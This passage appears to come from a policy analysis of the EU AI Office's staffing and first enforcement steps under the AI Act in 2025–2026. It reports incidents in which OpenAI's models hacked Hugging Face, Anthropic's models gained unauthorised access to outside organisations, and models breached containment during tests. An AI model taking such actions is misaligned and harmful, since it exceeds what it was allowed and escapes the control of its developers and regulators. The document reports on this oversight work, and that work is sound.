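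The first entry comes from Kroet (2024), who described the Office as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit. Her figures imply that about 60 people already worked there, so Voss's count of about 85 that December would mean a net gain of only about 25 in six months. The Office could hardly have filled 80 jobs in that time, so the gap in 2024 was mostly a normal start-up delay. By autumn 2025, such a delay was a weaker explanation, particularly for the post of safety unit head.

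The figures are plans, not authorised posts, so the Commission may not yet have had the money for some of the missing staff. Slow recruitment explains why the Commission missed its own targets, but those targets were well below what Voss and other critics wanted, so they are also asking for more posts.

The Commission has still managed to hire under its pay scales and citizenship rules. It recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds, and the safety unit grew to almost 40 people in about two years. The rules probably affect the search for a few senior scientists more than the hiring of lawyers or recent graduates.

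### Proposed remedies

Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain, told Politico that the Office needed competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as more resources. A special pay scale for AI specialists is the most obvious way to raise salaries. Paying 20 people an extra €50,000 each would cost €1 million a year, about a fifth of what the Commission planned to spend on external staff for the Omnibus tasks in 2027.

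Even with this supplement, a contract agent would earn less than a fifth of a seven-figure package. Other Commission staff with rare skills, such as cybersecurity experts, could reasonably ask for the supplement too. It would help most in recruiting academics and staff from Britain's institute, which can pay above typical civil-service rates. Longer first contracts might help as much and cost less, though the Commission would find it harder to dismiss a poor recruit.

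Secondments avoid some of the pay problem because national experts remain employed by their home governments. In a notice with a deadline of 25 November 2025, the European Commission sought an expert for two years, starting in the first quarter of 2026, which is a shorter wait than usual for the Office. But the notice was open only to EU member states, so Britain's institute could not lend anyone, and specialists from France or Germany would leave gaps in those countries' own small teams. An expert on a two-year term may also leave during a long investigation.

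The Commission could also select people faster. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, credits its rapid growth to an arrangement that freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. The EU could similarly open scientific posts to outsiders from the first day, which might have saved months in the search for the adviser. The main objection is that this would be less fair, because priority for insiders protects the careers of officials who passed a competition, and a quick appointment is easier to attack as favouritism. The 2026 call is a cautious step towards faster hiring, since the Commission started collecting candidates before it had the money to hire them, but it will work only if they are still available in 2027.

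Petropoulos and Reddel suggested a more drastic solution if internal rules made it impossible to hire outside scientists. The Office might then have to concentrate on regulation and leave the development of trustworthy AI to a new research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Abate's appointment weakens the case for this split, because the rules eventually allowed the Commission to hire an Oxford professor. A new institution would also compete with the Office for the same specialists.

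Some of the competition for AI experts may come from other Commission departments. In October 2026 an external group chaired by Catherine Day, a former secretary-general, advised the Commission to create AI leadership roles by mid-2027 as part of a wider reform of its civil service, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). If the Commission follows this advice, those departments will be looking for AI experts while the AI Office is trying to fill its 40 jobs.

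## Oversight carried out since August 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office used only the weakest of them. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in August 2026 and put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, corrective measures or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. The small staff may have slowed the work, but legal doubts about the first case and the short time since August explain the lack of stronger action at least as well.

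### The steps from dialogue to fine

The Office normally begins with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a provider's risk assessments and safeguards with the company and press for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an entry on its help site, calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. The Commission expected to intensify the dialogues after 2 August. The dialogues probably occupy many of the specialists a formal case would need.

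The Commission also saves effort by treating companies differently depending on whether they signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It has promised to trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests and more detailed ones, as Christoph explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta has not.

If dialogue fails, the Office can use its three formal powers in sequence: requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. Before evaluating a model, the Office can hold a further dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests. If the Office is considering corrective measures, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in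 which companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour.

Fines under Article 101 are the last resort, although a company can also be fined for obstructing the earlier steps. Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, while an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary platform, gives the full 3 percent or €15 million. The higher figure is probably right, because the article traces the lower one to a different rule, on misleading national authorities and testing bodies.

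The Commission has not published the staff time each step takes. The estimates in the table are rough and follow from the tasks involved.

| Step | Main staff | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Lawyers and technical specialists | Days or weeks to write, and much longer to check the answers |
| Evaluation | Engineers and specialists in each risk | Weeks or months per model, plus computing power and secure access |
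| Corrective measures | Lawyers and engineers together | Months of negotiation, then regular checks on the company |
| Fine | Mainly lawyers, with engineers to explain the evidence | Probably over a year, and longer if the company goes to court |

A few people can send the same questionnaire to 30 companies, but they cannot evaluate 30 models. Unless the EU AI Office adds staff or hires outside help, it can therefore evaluate models from only some of the companies it questions.

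*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. This would keep a small team from running out of time on a slow case, but it would also remove a reason to hurry.

### The August requests

The EU AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests 29 August, which cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

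The requests came in two sets. The first, on safety, covered how companies secure their models, use independent outside evaluators, and monitor models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen said the Office had enclosed guidance on conducting outside evaluations.

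The second set concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal dialogues with the Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. This set probably needed less staff time per company, because checking whether a company has published a document is much easier than judging whether its safeguards work.

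The requests probably went to more than 30 companies across both sets, though Mondaq gives that figure for the second set alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen counted about 10 companies in the safety set and about 20 in the copyright set, and Borak gives "more than 30" for the requests as a whole. If about 10 companies answered the safety questions, the AI safety unit's 38 people amount to almost four per company, whereas Arab 48's account of the answers implied about one.

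Sources also disagree about whether companies had to reply. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which can mean a voluntary request. Mondaq explains that, for the AI systems the Office now supervises, a company may decline to answer a simple request, which is less strict than a request by formal decision, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

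The August requests, however, concerned models, and Article 91 lets the Commission require information from model providers. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that requests would "become mandatory" once the powers took effect. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news report based on an interview with her, also describes the requests to several Chinese companies as binding. The requests were therefore very probably binding, despite their title.

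Each request had to set a deadline, but none of these accounts includes it. Virkkunen said on 9 November that every company had answered the safety questions and that her staff were analysing the replies (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The companies therefore took at most 11 weeks to reply.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first case to go beyond routine questions arose from incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin.

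On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security.

Virkkunen explained the reason to Portuguese journalists three days later. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. More staff in Brussels could compare reports and chase missing details sooner, but they could not report incidents that the developer had missed.

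Several news outlets called the case an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word but suggests a later legal stage than the Office had reached. When ECO asked Virkkunen on 9 November what might follow, she said that the first actions are always requests for information and that it was "also possible" to open investigations.

The Commission's account of 25 November mentions "first enforcement actions" but describes only requests for information. The Commission could be testing a model without having announced it, but a formal order to change or withdraw a major model would be hard to keep secret. The requests it announced on 2 December, to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, fall under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). They therefore don't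 count as part of the AI Office's record on models.

Further cases may come from outside the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two complaint channels that the Office has opened in addition to its channel for insiders at AI companies. Anyone who gives their name can complain about an AI system under the Office's supervision, and a company that builds products on another firm's model can complain about that firm. These companies may supply the most useful evidence on models, because they know when the documentation they received is incomplete.

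### Experts and contractors

The largest group of outside experts is the AI Act's scientific panel of 60. Its members took office on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They advise on how to evaluate and classify models, and they can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. An alert can lead officials to carry out an evaluation sooner than they might have otherwise.

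The panel gives the Office access to people it would struggle to employ. Ten of the 60 members on the European Commission's list come from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland. They include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States, whose citizenship would normally exclude them from jobs at the Office. Most members work at universities, and all have signed declarations of confidentiality.

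Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October about loss of control. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. They then contributed questions to the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received. On 23 November, almost six months after their appointment, members were still working out the scope of the panel's own first projects.

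National authorities can also ask the panel for help, so the Office does not have the experts to itself.

Contractors can offer more working hours than the panel. The European Commission put technical assistance for AI safety out to tender, including a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to its help site. The Capgemini consortium that includes France's LNE is one of the AI Office's contractors. The Commission's description of the tender does not give its value, which would be the best guide to how many evaluators the Office can call on.

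ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, can help most with the parts of the August answers about protecting models and containing them during tests, though its access to the models depends partly on developers.

None of these outsiders can send a binding request, order a company to withdraw a model or impose a fine. Officials have to choose the cases, write the contractors' instructions, notice badly designed tests and defend the decision afterwards. A consulting firm may also have AI developers among its clients, so Commission staff have to check for conflicts of interest. Outside help therefore works best if the Office already has experienced staff, and each new contract takes up some of their time.

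### Has a lack of staff weakened enforcement?

Some evidence supports the Office's critics. The Office sent its detailed questions about the summer's incidents more than three months after its powers began, and it was still analysing the August answers in November. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and the Office had used most of that period to ask questions.

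But a larger team might not have gone much faster. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces with a larger and more experienced team. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months after the rules took effect in August 2023, but none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The lack of a fine after four months is therefore no evidence of understaffing. The lack of a formal proceeding is slightly better evidence, and would become much stronger if it lasted well into 2027.

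The order of the steps also causes delay. Unless the panel raises an alert, the Office can evaluate a model only after finding the company's information insufficient, so it first had to wait for the answers.

The law may be the biggest obstacle in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, which the Act's exemption for work before a model's release may cover. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules to the test phase, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The companies could challenge this reading in court. More lawyers would help the Commission prepare its argument, but could not remove the legal uncertainty. The Commission may be able to avoid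 the question by asking how the companies have since changed their risk assessments, because those assessments also cover models already on sale.

It is harder to show that the Commission has held back out of fear of the United States. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, and warned of "a very big price". This warning gives the Commission a reason for caution, but the only two companies Virkkunen has publicly singled out are American. She told dpa-AFX that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Political pressure could still affect a later decision on a fine, which would cost an American company far more than answering questions.

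Axel Voss, who had called for a much larger staff, also blames the Commission's working methods. Those methods explain the evidence since August at least as well as a lack of staff does, because the Commission prefers dialogue before formal action, a policy it could have kept with twice the staff.

The Commission maintains that its tools are sufficient and that it had set up the necessary structures and skills before August. Mätzler gives these claims some support. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and writes that the August requests show that the Office "has done its homework". His firm earns money from companies that need to comply, so he has an interest in taking enforcement seriously, but he also has direct experience of the requests from the companies' side. The requests suggest that the staff could at least ask competent questions.

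Staffing is more likely to limit the next step. Virkkunen told journalists that advanced models had become so complex to assess that the work takes great expertise and enough time. She was explaining why the Office had sent companies guidance on hiring outside evaluators, but the same applies to her own staff. The exemption for testing does not apply to models already on sale, and the Office can demand access to them. If some of the August answers prove insufficient and the Office evaluates none of the models concerned during 2027, a lack of engineers will be a much more convincing explanation than it was in the first four months.
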